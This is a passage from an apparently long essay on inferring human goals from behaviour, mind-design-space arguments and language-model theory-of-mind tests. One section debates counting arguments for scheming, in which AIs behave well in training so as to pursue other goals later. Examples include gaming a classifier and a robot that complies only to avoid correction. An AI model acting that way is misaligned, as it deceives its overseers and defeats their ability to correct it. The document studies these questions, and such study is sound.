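The jigsaw calculation assumes that β is positive, meaning that the owner tends to choose what serves her goal. No amount of watching her can establish this. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe an agent as a reward function paired with a planner that may be rational, biased or perverse, and an observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

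Three owners could lay the plates around the jigsaw every evening for different reasons. The first wants the jigsaw kept and acts sensibly. The second wants it cleared but is anti-rational, so she reliably chooses whatever frustrates her wishes. The third has no goal, and her planner produces the same behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

In the numerical example, an anti-rational owner has β = −2. Suppose the robot considers this as likely as β = 2, so that each combination of goal and planner has a prior probability of 0.25.

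| Hypothesis | Chance that she works around the jigsaw | Probability after one evening | Probability after two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wants it kept, β = 2 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Wants it kept, β = −2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Wants it cleared, β = 2 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Wants it cleared, β = −2 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The probabilities of the two hypotheses in which she wants it kept add up to 0.5 after any number of evenings. The robot becomes very good at predicting her behaviour without learning anything about what she wants.

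If a robot favours rationality at the start, giving anti-rationality a probability of only 0.01, the probability that she wants the jigsaw kept rises each evening towards 0.99 but never passes it. That limit comes entirely from the robot's starting assumption.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general theorem, that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function it receives and always output the policy. More data can't help, since their observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Some familiar ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and an observer can resolve some other ambiguities by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

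The robot can't settle the question by asking her, because her policy also determines what she says. The anti-rational owner says "please leave it" because saying so will frustrate her wish to have it cleared. Natural selection wouldn't eliminate people like her either, because it acts on behaviour. A creature that wants to starve but always acts against its goals eats just as well as one that wants to eat and acts on that goal.

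### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner cannot use Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple explanations, to dismiss the anti-rational owner, even though she sounds like a needlessly complicated hypothesis. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something in a given programming language.

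Their argument begins with the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the person's behaviour. Running the planner on the reward function yields her policy, so a program for the policy needs at most a few more instructions than a program for the pair. A few further instructions are enough to turn the policy into an absurd pair. One such pair combines a reward that is always zero with a planner that always outputs her policy. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and 0 for everything else, with a planner that chooses the largest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits, but they only restate her behaviour without explaining it.

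The anti-rational version of a sensible description is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs, one in front of the planner and one in front of the reward function.

These results assume a language in which such basic operations add few bits to a description. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the operations add at most c bits, and they require c to be small. They concede that somebody could invent a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name and all the others have very long descriptions. No agreed definition of a reasonable language rules this out.

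Even a small c can allow a large difference in probability. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of ten bits would make one pair about a thousand times more likely than the other. A particular language could therefore heavily favour the sensible owner over the anti-rational one. But the bound is the same in both directions, so it could just as well favour the anti-rational owner. Simplicity might favour one owner, but we have no reason to trust that it favours the right one.

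Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, and argue but don't prove, that the description people would endorse is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A full description of a person's irrationality would have to include details such as exactly how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it affects what she will pay for wine less. Judgements of what counts as irrational also differ between cultures, and even within one person from day to day. This makes the conjecture plausible for a complete account of human error. It is less relevant to the jigsaw, because people who disagree about subtle biases still agree that the owner is not trying to defeat her own wishes.

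Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Adding the program's running time to its length still leaves an absurd pair of planner and reward function among the simplest. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes the standard examples, but one could build others that divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function.

### The mistakes are the hard part

Christiano arrived at a similar problem by asking what a helpful AI would need to know. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it far from solved.

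The difficulty is that an AI needs to do better than the people it learns from. With a perfectly accurate model of its owner, the robot can predict that she will leave the jigsaw on the table for another month, and it can imitate her by leaving it there too. To help her, it must know whether she wants the delay or is making a mistake, which it can't determine from the accuracy of its predictions. Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair" because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour the AI should keep and which it should correct.

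Researchers had mostly used simple models of human error, such as a random tendency to pick worse actions. Christiano thinks this is adequate in narrow domains like driving from one place to another, but not for designing a city or running a company. He objects that humans "are not rational agents with some noise on top". If the human brain optimises any single thing, it might be reproductive success, which is not what we want an AI to pursue on our behalf. He expects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be about as hard as writing a complete model of their behaviour.

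A system that attributes too few mistakes to people can misjudge what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann mention one that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from the resulting purchases that they must really like the products. Attributing mistakes freely is also dangerous. They observe that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from her.

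Recent work on identifiability, the question of which reward functions the data can rule out, is mostly about what remains unknown once the planner is fixed. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, for a noisy agent like the one in the jigsaw example, a family of reward functions produces the same behaviour even if the planner is exactly right. For instance, giving the agent a bonus for entering a situation and taking back the equivalent amount when it leaves doesn't change its choices, because the two cancel out. Researchers can deal with this by adding a convention that selects one reward function from the family.

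No such convention helps if the planner is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that an algorithm will still return a well-defined reward function in that case, but it need not be the agent's own. The robot that mistook procrastination for affection would find no sign of the error in its output.

### Where the assumptions could come from

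People constantly infer one another's goals and often agree. Since the theorem applies to humans too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and say that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They still hope to find a small set of assumptions that would let an AI infer the rest from enough data.

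Examining an agent's reasoning as well as its behaviour can give more evidence about its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice bets on a strong hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same bet either way, but her reasoning differs, so someone who could read it might be able to tell which goal she had. They would first have to know what the parts of her reasoning stood for, because the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

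A learner could also get the assumptions from people. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone is not enough, and proposes collecting examples of people acting on tasks whose rewards the researchers already know. Researchers could ask a hundred people to protect a jigsaw while laying a table and another hundred to get rid of it, then train a network to infer the goal from what each person did. The network would also learn typical human mistakes, including ones nobody had listed. What it learned might not carry over to the goals people choose for themselves, which they may pursue quite differently from assigned tasks.

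Human speech is a much larger source. People constantly explain one another's behaviour, complain that somebody forgot or was too proud to ask, and say they regret their own decisions. A system trained on enough of this talk, as a language model is, can pick up the shared assumptions in the form people use.

This is partly a concession to the view that only a humanlike mind could understand us. A learner can use what people say they want only if it assumes that such statements tend to be true, and the theorem implies that the statements alone can't establish this. Learning from labelled examples requires a similar assumption, that people who accept a task are trying to do it.

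To choose between the sensible owner and the anti-rational one, the robot needs only one bit of information, which a programmer can supply by requiring β to be positive. Describing human error in detail takes far more information, but the robot can learn much of it from people once it has that bit. The assumptions have to come from humans, but humans can supply them without building human faculties into the machine.

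The theorem also leaves much of what I have called understanding untouched, because every pair that fits a person's behaviour predicts the same behaviour.

A robot that knew the owner's policy perfectly would know that she would object to losing the jigsaw, whichever pair it used to describe her. It could even predict that her friends, if asked, would say she wanted to keep it. The choice of pair begins to matter when her words and actions are a poor guide to what she wants, or when the robot acts on her behalf and must decide which goal to serve.

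No real learner, however, has a person's complete policy. It has records of what the person did in some situations and must infer what they would do in others. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this problem for AI systems. A system's behaviour may be consistent with several internal models of the world, which can imply different actions when circumstances change, so an observer may be able to narrow its next action only to a set of possibilities. A robot that has watched its owner protect a jigsaw faces the same difficulty when she leaves an unfamiliar object on the table.

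## From many possible minds to a probability, 2010 to 2024

Forecasting what a future mind will be like requires a prior over mind designs, just as inferring a person's goals from behaviour requires starting assumptions. The size of mind design space alone doesn't supply that prior. Even if most possible minds are very unlike ours, it doesn't follow that the first superintelligence will probably be unlike ours. Almost all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but the next book to appear will probably make sense, because authors don't choose their letters at random.

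### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

In the paper that describes humanity as a tight cluster, Bostrom compares an AI with an intelligent alien. He would not be very surprised if the alien cared about food, injury or its offspring, because evolution tends to produce such concerns. If it came from a social species, it might also resent free-riders or worry about its reputation. He says an AI need not care about any of these things. The comparison already provides a small part of a prior, because how a mind came about is evidence of what it is likely to want.

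Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, namely that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. One objection is that a very intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be moved to act on them. David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anybody to act would answer this, but Bostrom doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent might have stronger desires that override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very dim agent could not hold a very complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

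In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, because he thinks it is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. To deny the thesis for one of the remaining goals, he argues, someone would have to believe that a human society with huge resources and a million years to work in could not build an efficient agent with that goal, and that no pattern of rewards could train one. These are very strong claims, so the case that such agents are possible is good.

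But the argument applies equally to every goal, so we can't use it to predict which goal an AI will have. Armstrong accepts this, and says that a specific team will build the first AIs with specific methods, probably aiming at a narrow part of the space of goals. He regards the thesis mainly as a warning to designers that high intelligence will not guarantee good goals. Bostrom similarly notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whichever goal one likes.

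Bostrom and Armstrong reach different conclusions when they come closer to estimating probabilities. Bostrom says it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. Armstrong says that human goals are the easiest for us to understand and therefore the easiest to try to put into an AI. Bostrom's claim is plausible if programmers have to write the goal out, because "count the grains" is short, while Armstrong's is plausible if what matters is which goals designers know how to aim at. Both wrote before developers made general-purpose systems by training them on human text, which contains many examples of people pursuing human goals and hardly any of people counting grains of sand.

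Bostrom also suggests three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want or do. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they meant to give it. If they make it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. And if we know almost nothing about its final goal, we can still ask what would be useful for nearly any goal, such as continuing to exist and not letting anyone change the goal.

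None of these methods uses the size of mind design space. A language model doesn't fit neatly into two of them, because its developers aim at a goal without writing it down, and it learns much from human writing without being a copy of any person. The method based on useful means applies more directly to understanding. An agent that lives among people will achieve almost any goal better if it can predict them, so we should expect a superintelligence to learn about human goals even if we don't know its own goal.

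### Infinitely many programs

Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program and every program as a string of binary digits, so each mind corresponds to a whole number. He proves that there are infinitely many minds by starting with one whose favourite number is N, copying it, changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeating. He gets another infinite family by adding a delay after each step of a mind's computation and making the delay longer in each new copy. He concludes that the hundred billion or so humans who have ever lived are a tiny subset of fixed size in an infinite mind design space.

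Yampolskiy's infinite set of possible minds cannot have a uniform prior, although it might look like the strongest possible form of the argument from size. Probabilities have to add up to one. If each of infinitely many minds had the same probability above zero, the total would be infinite, and if each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero. Anyone who assigns probabilities to all of these minds must therefore give some a higher probability than others.

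Talking about proportions instead doesn't help, because the proportion of humanlike minds depends on the order in which the minds are listed. Yampolskiy's favourite-number construction also works on a program that simulates a human brain, so there are infinitely many humanlike minds too. A list of all the minds could alternate one humanlike mind with nine others, or nine humanlike minds with one other. Both lists would eventually include every mind, but humanlike minds would make up 10% of the first and 90% of the second.

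Yudkowsky had avoided an infinite space of minds by considering only those that fit in a trillion bits. Such a limit makes it possible to give every string of bits the same probability, but nothing about the space requires doing so.

### Twenty bits or ten

A common alternative is to weight minds by description length. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each binary digit, a particular program of n digits comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, so each extra digit halves its chances. As long as no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one, the probabilities of all programs add up to no more than one, even though there are infinitely many. Yampolskiy proposes measuring the complexity of mind designs by the length of their shortest descriptions, and suggests that minds with very compressed descriptions might be easier to discover.

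Suppose we want a household robot to leave alone anything someone is still making, including a half-finished jigsaw. Suppose also that this trait takes 20 bits to specify, like 20 yes-or-no design choices that must all be right. If we make each choice by flipping a coin, the robot will have the trait with probability 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

Now suppose the robot has already learned 1,000 concepts from records of human life, and one of them is "somebody's unfinished project". To specify the trait, we only need to say which concept the robot should respect. Picking one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), so a random choice succeeds about once in a thousand. The same trait has become about a thousand times more probable because we have taken the concepts as given. If we also assume the designers have narrowed the choice to eight concepts, three bits are enough and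 the probability is one in eight.

The length of a description depends on what is already known, so two people can both appeal to simplicity and reach opposite forecasts. Human preferences look very complicated to someone who starts from a blank computer. They look much simpler to someone who starts from a network trained on a large part of the internet, because the description only has to pick them out from what the network has already learned.

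Knowledge doesn't always help, though. Picking one concept out of a billion takes 30 bits, which is more than the 20 we started with. Pointing to a known concept saves bits only when describing it from scratch would take more, as it surely would for the whole of what people want. The pointers also don't all have to be the same length. An efficient code gives short names to things that come up often, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. Other people's unfinished projects may come up fairly often in a household, so that concept could have a short name too.

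Nobody trains a robot by choosing concepts at random. Suppose each training episode rules out half of the remaining wrong concepts, because a robot that followed them would do something its trainers penalise. If there are 999 wrong concepts at the start, about one is left after ten episodes, so the intended concept has a probability of about a half. After twenty, its probability is about 99.9%.

This is less encouraging if the rivals include "leave alone whatever would get me told off". That concept recommends the right action in every episode, so training never rules it out. If one such rival starts out as probable as the intended concept, the probability of the intended concept can't rise above a half, and with nine such rivals it can't rise above a tenth. The forecast depends on how many concepts fit all the training and how much weight each of them has, and we can't work out either from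 the total number of possible minds.

### The minds people would build

In 2012, a reader who asked about the AIs that researchers could invent in the near future conceded that even this small set might be scattered across a large region of mind design space. This matters because a few designs can be as far apart as many. Another participant in the discussion said that the chance of getting a particular kind of AI has almost nothing to do with its share of mind space, because people would get it either by choosing it or by narrowly missing something else they were aiming for.

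Quintin Pope, who researches how neural networks form values, developed the objection after Yudkowsky appeared on a podcast in 2023. Yudkowsky had described a giant sphere of possible minds, with all humans in one tiny corner because their minds differ only superficially. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) calls this image extremely misleading. He says that real data with many dimensions hardly ever fill a sphere and instead lie along thin strands with vast gaps between them. He expects the same of the minds that people could build soon.

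He has two main reasons. The first is that few learning methods work well. The best systems of 2023 learned mostly by predicting their input, with a little reinforcement learning to direct what they had learned, and he thinks the brain does something similar. Researchers were looking for whatever worked on language, mostly without trying to copy the brain, so he takes the similarity as evidence that good methods are rare. The second is that most of the available training data is human text, which should make the resulting minds more humanlike than their learning methods alone would.

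Pope also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting only 40 numbers, although the network had nearly 30 million. This is good evidence that a trained network can vary in far fewer ways than its size suggests. It is weaker evidence that the network will resemble a person, because a set of minds that vary in only a few ways can still include some very unlike ours. His argument about data addresses resemblance more directly. But a system may predict human writing very well without working the way the writers do. Reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of training since he wrote, so "a little" now describes it less accurately.

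Pope also responds to Yudkowsky's claim that it would be hard to get an AI to duplicate a strawberry down to the level of cells without destroying the world as a side effect. He argues that developers can give a model a tendency roughly to the extent that they have examples of it. They have practically no examples of anyone copying strawberries this way, but a great many of people acting on human values. If he is right, a prior based on the length of a goal's description is misleading for trained systems, and strange but simple goals are less likely than Bostrom's remark about sand suggests. One difficulty is that human text also contains many examples of deceit and spite.

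The disagreement continued over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), a critical review, the book's central thesis is that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. Unlike the argument from size, this thesis is about minds that people will build. The reviewers object that the book supports it with an analogy to natural selection rather than a testable theory.

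Pope had already criticised that analogy. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people often don't want children, and Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training can't reliably control what a mind wants. Pope answers that natural selection shaped only the brain's way of learning and its built-in rewards. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could hardly have learned to value it. An AI trained on human text will presumably have a concept of what people want while developers are still shaping its goals. The pointer in the calculation above requires such a concept. Having it makes it possible for training to select the right goal, but other concepts may fit the training just as well.

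### What random networks compute

Pope's argument relies on a view about which minds training tends to produce. Researchers can study a simple version of that question by experiment. A neural network's weights determine its function, meaning the output it gives for each possible input. Many different settings of the weights can produce the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied how often randomly chosen weights produce each function.

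The researchers used a network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units, and one output. The inputs and output could each be 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network can represent almost all of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often they got each function.

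Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws, though almost certainly none would have come up even twice if all functions were equally likely. The counts closely fitted a formula in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. By this formula, the most common function comes up about once in 89 draws, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since a function much rarer than one in ten billion would probably not have appeared.

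The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm could greatly shorten their lists of outputs. Roughly, a network that always answers 0 will still do so after most small changes to its weights, while a list with no pattern constrains the weights much more. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a result by Dingle and colleagues (2018) that, for many systems that turn inputs into outputs, the upper limit on an output's probability falls exponentially as the output's complexity rises. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that the network generalised badly when trained on complex, random-looking functions. A bias towards simplicity is useful only because the patterns that people want networks to learn tend to be fairly simple.

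Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors, rather than choosing weights at random. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that this procedure picks roughly evenly among all the weight settings that fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption on a series of standard networks and datasets in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They estimated how likely training was to arrive at a particular function, and compared this with how common the function would be among random networks that fit the same data. The two probabilities matched well. They concluded that the bias towards simple functions comes mainly from how weights correspond to functions, and that the training procedure makes only smaller differences.

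These findings are harder to apply to a large language model. Valle Pérez and colleagues found a similar bias in a larger network that labelled 1,000 small photographs, but nobody can count the functions of a system with billions of weights. Mingard and colleagues also trained their networks until they made no errors on the training data. A language model can't reach that point, because nobody can perfectly predict the next word of every text, and developers then train it further with rewards. Training a language model very probably doesn't draw evenly from all possible functions either, since large networks also generalise well, but the particular numbers from these studies don't carry over.

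The experiments measure the simplicity of a list of outputs, so they also do not show that training favours humanlike minds. A function that predicts people accurately may well be the simplest one that fits a huge record of human behaviour, but simplicity does not obviously favour a system that cares about the people it predicts.

### Four-digit addition

The most prominent use of such evidence against a counting argument came in February 2024. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form of these arguments. We are drawing from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, so without a strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X. In a report on scheming, Carlsmith had discussed a version in which the Xs are schemers, AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue other goals later. Many different goals could lead an AI to scheme, but an AI needs a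 fairly specific goal to value good behavior for its own sake. So there are "more" schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect to get one.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network that generalises from its training data has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that merely memorises the data can do anything on new inputs. More functions fit the second description, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that memorise and then fail on anything new.

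They work this out for a network trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, which makes about 10 to the power of 430,100,828 ways of assigning a sum to every pair. The training set had 992 problems, which leaves about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions that get perfect scores in training. The network learned to add even though almost all of those functions give wrong answers to the remaining problems.

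Networks can also learn the bad functions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on new examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else. In one illustration, ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right, even though bad networks lay close to it.

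Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "the AI schemes" and "it doesn't", each gets 50%, but if we list a million goals that lead to scheming and one that doesn't, scheming becomes almost certain. The principle works for dice only because people make them so that each side is equally likely to come up.

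This objection is decisive against anyone who treats the count as a probability. Carlsmith, however, prefers what he calls a hazy version of the argument, in which the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight, absent evidence against it, because there seem to be many ways to end up with one. Belrose and Pope seem to go too far in thinking their criticism applies equally to this version. Somebody with a hundred unlabelled keys should not be confident that the first one will open the shed, even though nothing guarantees that each key is equally likely to work. Spreading confidence across the possibilities can be a reasonable response to ignorance, but it is only a starting point and should carry little weight once there is evidence about how training works.

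They also doubt that a trained AI will have a separate "goal slot" whose contents could vary while everything else stayed the same. They regard talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour. Their example is a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and a classifier picks the one least likely to end in a lawsuit. Even with a vast number of proposals, they argue, the system would find some odd plan that happened to fool the classifier, such as cleaning the room constantly and never operating, rather than blackmail the management into cancelling all surgery. The example shows that a crude internal objective need not produce a grand strategy. It is less reassuring about systems that developers train to carry out long plans, since people pursue explicit goals flexibly without having a separate slot for them in their heads.

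### Counting weights instead of functions

The best reply to the parody is that it counts the wrong things. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a proper counting argument predicts that networks will generalise.

Suppose, for example, that a network's memory holds 1,000 bits. Storing the training answers one by one takes 600 bits and leaves 400 free, so 2⁴⁰⁰ settings of the memory memorise the answers. A general rule that produces the same answers takes 100 bits and leaves 900 free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings follow the rule, 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many. The 400 free bits may change how the memorising network answers new questions, so they can give many different functions. The 900 free bits don't affect the rule, so all those settings give the same function. Memorising therefore looks far more likely than learning the rule if we count functions,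 but far less likely if we count settings. Valle Pérez and colleagues found something like this when they sampled real networks.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, concluded in a later review that counting and simplicity are equivalent, because a simpler specification leaves more bits free. He then applied the corrected method to goals. A program that takes its goal from whatever random bits come next is shorter than one that spells out helpfulness. So even a count that correctly predicts successful addition could favour an AI with an arbitrary goal.

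That reply defends the style of argument, but its conclusion needs further assumptions. It assumes that an AI reads its goal from somewhere, as a program reads a value from memory, which Belrose and Pope deny. It also assumes that training doesn't change the goal. But training changes whatever makes the network perform worse, and most wrong goals would do that unless the AI already understood its situation and behaved well to protect its goal, whatever that goal was. Byrnes accepts that this requires abilities that random networks don't have, and that keeping track of both the truth and a cover story takes extra computation, which makes such an AI somewhat less likely. He says his argument is about powerful AI, which is already assumed to have those abilities.

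A second reviewer used experiments to make the case. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. An enormous number of strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent learned none of them. Byrnes answered that an agent this simple could never work out that pleasing its trainers would serve some other purpose.

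Each side seems to be right about a different kind of goal. When a wrong goal leads to different behaviour in training, a modest number of well-chosen examples can often remove it, and the number of wrong goals hardly matters. The coin experiment provides little evidence about goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training. For those, the outcome depends on how much weight training gives to each goal, which neither side has measured. Belrose and Pope briefly offer reasons to think training disfavours schemers, for instance that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, while a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance. These reasons are plausible but too weak to support the essay's estimate of perhaps a 0.1% chance that scheming arises by itself, and refuting an argument for scheming does not rule scheming out.

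The dispute affects whether a machine will understand human goals very differently from whether it will adopt them. If a robot fails to foresee its owner's annoyance about the jigsaw, it will make wrong predictions, which training can penalise. The evidence that networks generalise is therefore encouraging for anyone who hopes that machines will understand human goals. But if the robot foresees her annoyance perfectly and leaves the jigsaw alone only to avoid a scolding, its trainers will see no error to correct, even though it hasn't adopted her goals.

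## What language models have learned about people, 2020 to 2026

Language models learn to predict what people write, which is a good reason to expect them to understand human goals. Since 2020, researchers have tested how well the models understand these goals.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

The best-known tests are based on the story about Sally's marble. Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, used newly written stories because the old ones were probably in the models' training data. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, which tests whether the model has followed the story. In the other, with the bag still closed, she calls a friend to say what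 she has just found, and the right answer is "chocolate".

A model could get this right by always repeating the label, or by assuming that characters in such stories are always wrong. Kosinski therefore added three versions in which Sam knows the truth, because she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what is inside. He then copied all four versions with popcorn and chocolate swapped. There were 40 such tasks, and to solve one, a model had to complete both sentences correctly in all eight stories. Random guessing between the two snacks would solve about one task in 65,536.

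The oldest models solved none of Kosinski's false-belief tasks. Two of OpenAI's models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20%, and a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. Nobody had designed these models to track beliefs. Kosinski suggests that they may have gained the ability as a by-product of learning language, since it is hard to continue a story about people with different beliefs without keeping track of who believes what.

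Most of these controls were a response to criticism. In the first version of the study, GPT-3.5 had seemed to do as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then made small changes to the stories. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark himself would think the cat was still in the basket.

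Ullman argues that one failure like this should count for more than many successes. A machine that answers a hundred easy multiplication questions but cannot work out 213 × 261 has probably memorised the easy answers, so nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to being able to multiply.

The comparison is a good one, but the reason a model fails matters. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-bag story step by step and concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. That mistake concerns how bags and eyesight work as much as it concerns minds.

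People also make mistakes on the altered stories. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave them to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. If a single failure proved that a system had no theory of mind, many humans would lack one too. Ullman could rightly reply that we have a great deal of other evidence about humans, but that means the altered stories can't settle the question by themselves.

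Strachan and colleagues also compared the models with people on a wider set of tests, running each test on each model in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at following false beliefs, recognising irony, understanding hints, and explaining stories that involve lies or misdirection. Results were similar on new items with the same logic, so memory of published tests was not the main explanation.

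GPT-4 did badly only at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa visits her friend Jill, who has just put up new curtains, and calls the curtains horrible. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't say. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that she knew or that she didn't, GPT-4 got every question of this kind right. It had made the inference but had been too cautious to state it. Llama 2, a weaker model from Meta, had beaten humans on the original test, but further checks suggested that its score came from a tendency to say that people didn't know things, rather than from better understanding.

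### What she thinks and what she will do

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced all the models involved. Newer tests measure whether a model can use what it knows about somebody's beliefs. Suppose the household robot knocks a jigsaw piece under the sofa while its owner is out. The robot should say that she doesn't know this, and predict that she will search the table and the box when she wants that piece. A model could answer the first question correctly and still predict that she will go straight to the sofa.

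*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses short stories to test separately whether a model can say what a character is aware of, predict what she will do, and judge whether her behaviour makes sense. Leading models were accurate about what characters knew but often struggled to use this to predict or judge their actions.

The gap is still very large in some small models. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified mental states in 99.4% of these stories but predicted the resulting behaviour in only 28.9%. The questions have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. The model did worse than that, probably because it predicted what somebody who knew all the facts in the story would do.

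A reminder about the character's mental state raised the figure to 63.2%. This suggests that the model had relevant knowledge but failed to use it, although Saxena and colleagues caution that such an improvement doesn't prove the knowledge was already there. A solved example raised the figure to 66.0% but reduced the model's accuracy at judging behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%. Neither the original gap nor this trade-off would have been visible in a single average score.

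Larger and newer models do much better, at least in games described in text. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models in a game where they had to act on other players' beliefs. For example, the model's teammate sees a ball go into a box and leaves the room. An opponent then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. The team earns a point if the teammate can correctly say what is in the box, and the model can give up half a point to tell the teammate beforehand. It should do so here, but not if the teammate saw the swap or if an opponent has to answer instead.

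Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to choose an action without first reasoning in writing, but the most recent models reached human level. When the models could reason in writing first, many older ones also did well, and the best were almost perfect. The human comparison comes from only ten people, whom Ackerman recruited through online AI alignment groups, so it mainly shows that the game is playable.

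Without written reasoning, even the newest models did not reliably ask a teammate what had changed when their own character had left the room and might have missed something. People found this task no harder than the others. A mind that understood others by using itself as the model ought to recognise its own ignorance at least as well as other people's, but the models did worse at recognising their own. They seem to have learned about beliefs mostly in the third person, as one would from reading stories.

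Anticipating an opponent is harder than tracking who saw a ball move, because the opponent is also anticipating you. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 251 people and about 2,100 separate runs of language models on two such games. In the first, the player was an employee deciding whether to work or shirk, and a computer program that adapted to the player was the employer, deciding whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 shirked more than 95% of the time and earned much less, but it earned about as much as people when the researchers had it predict the employer's choice before making its own.

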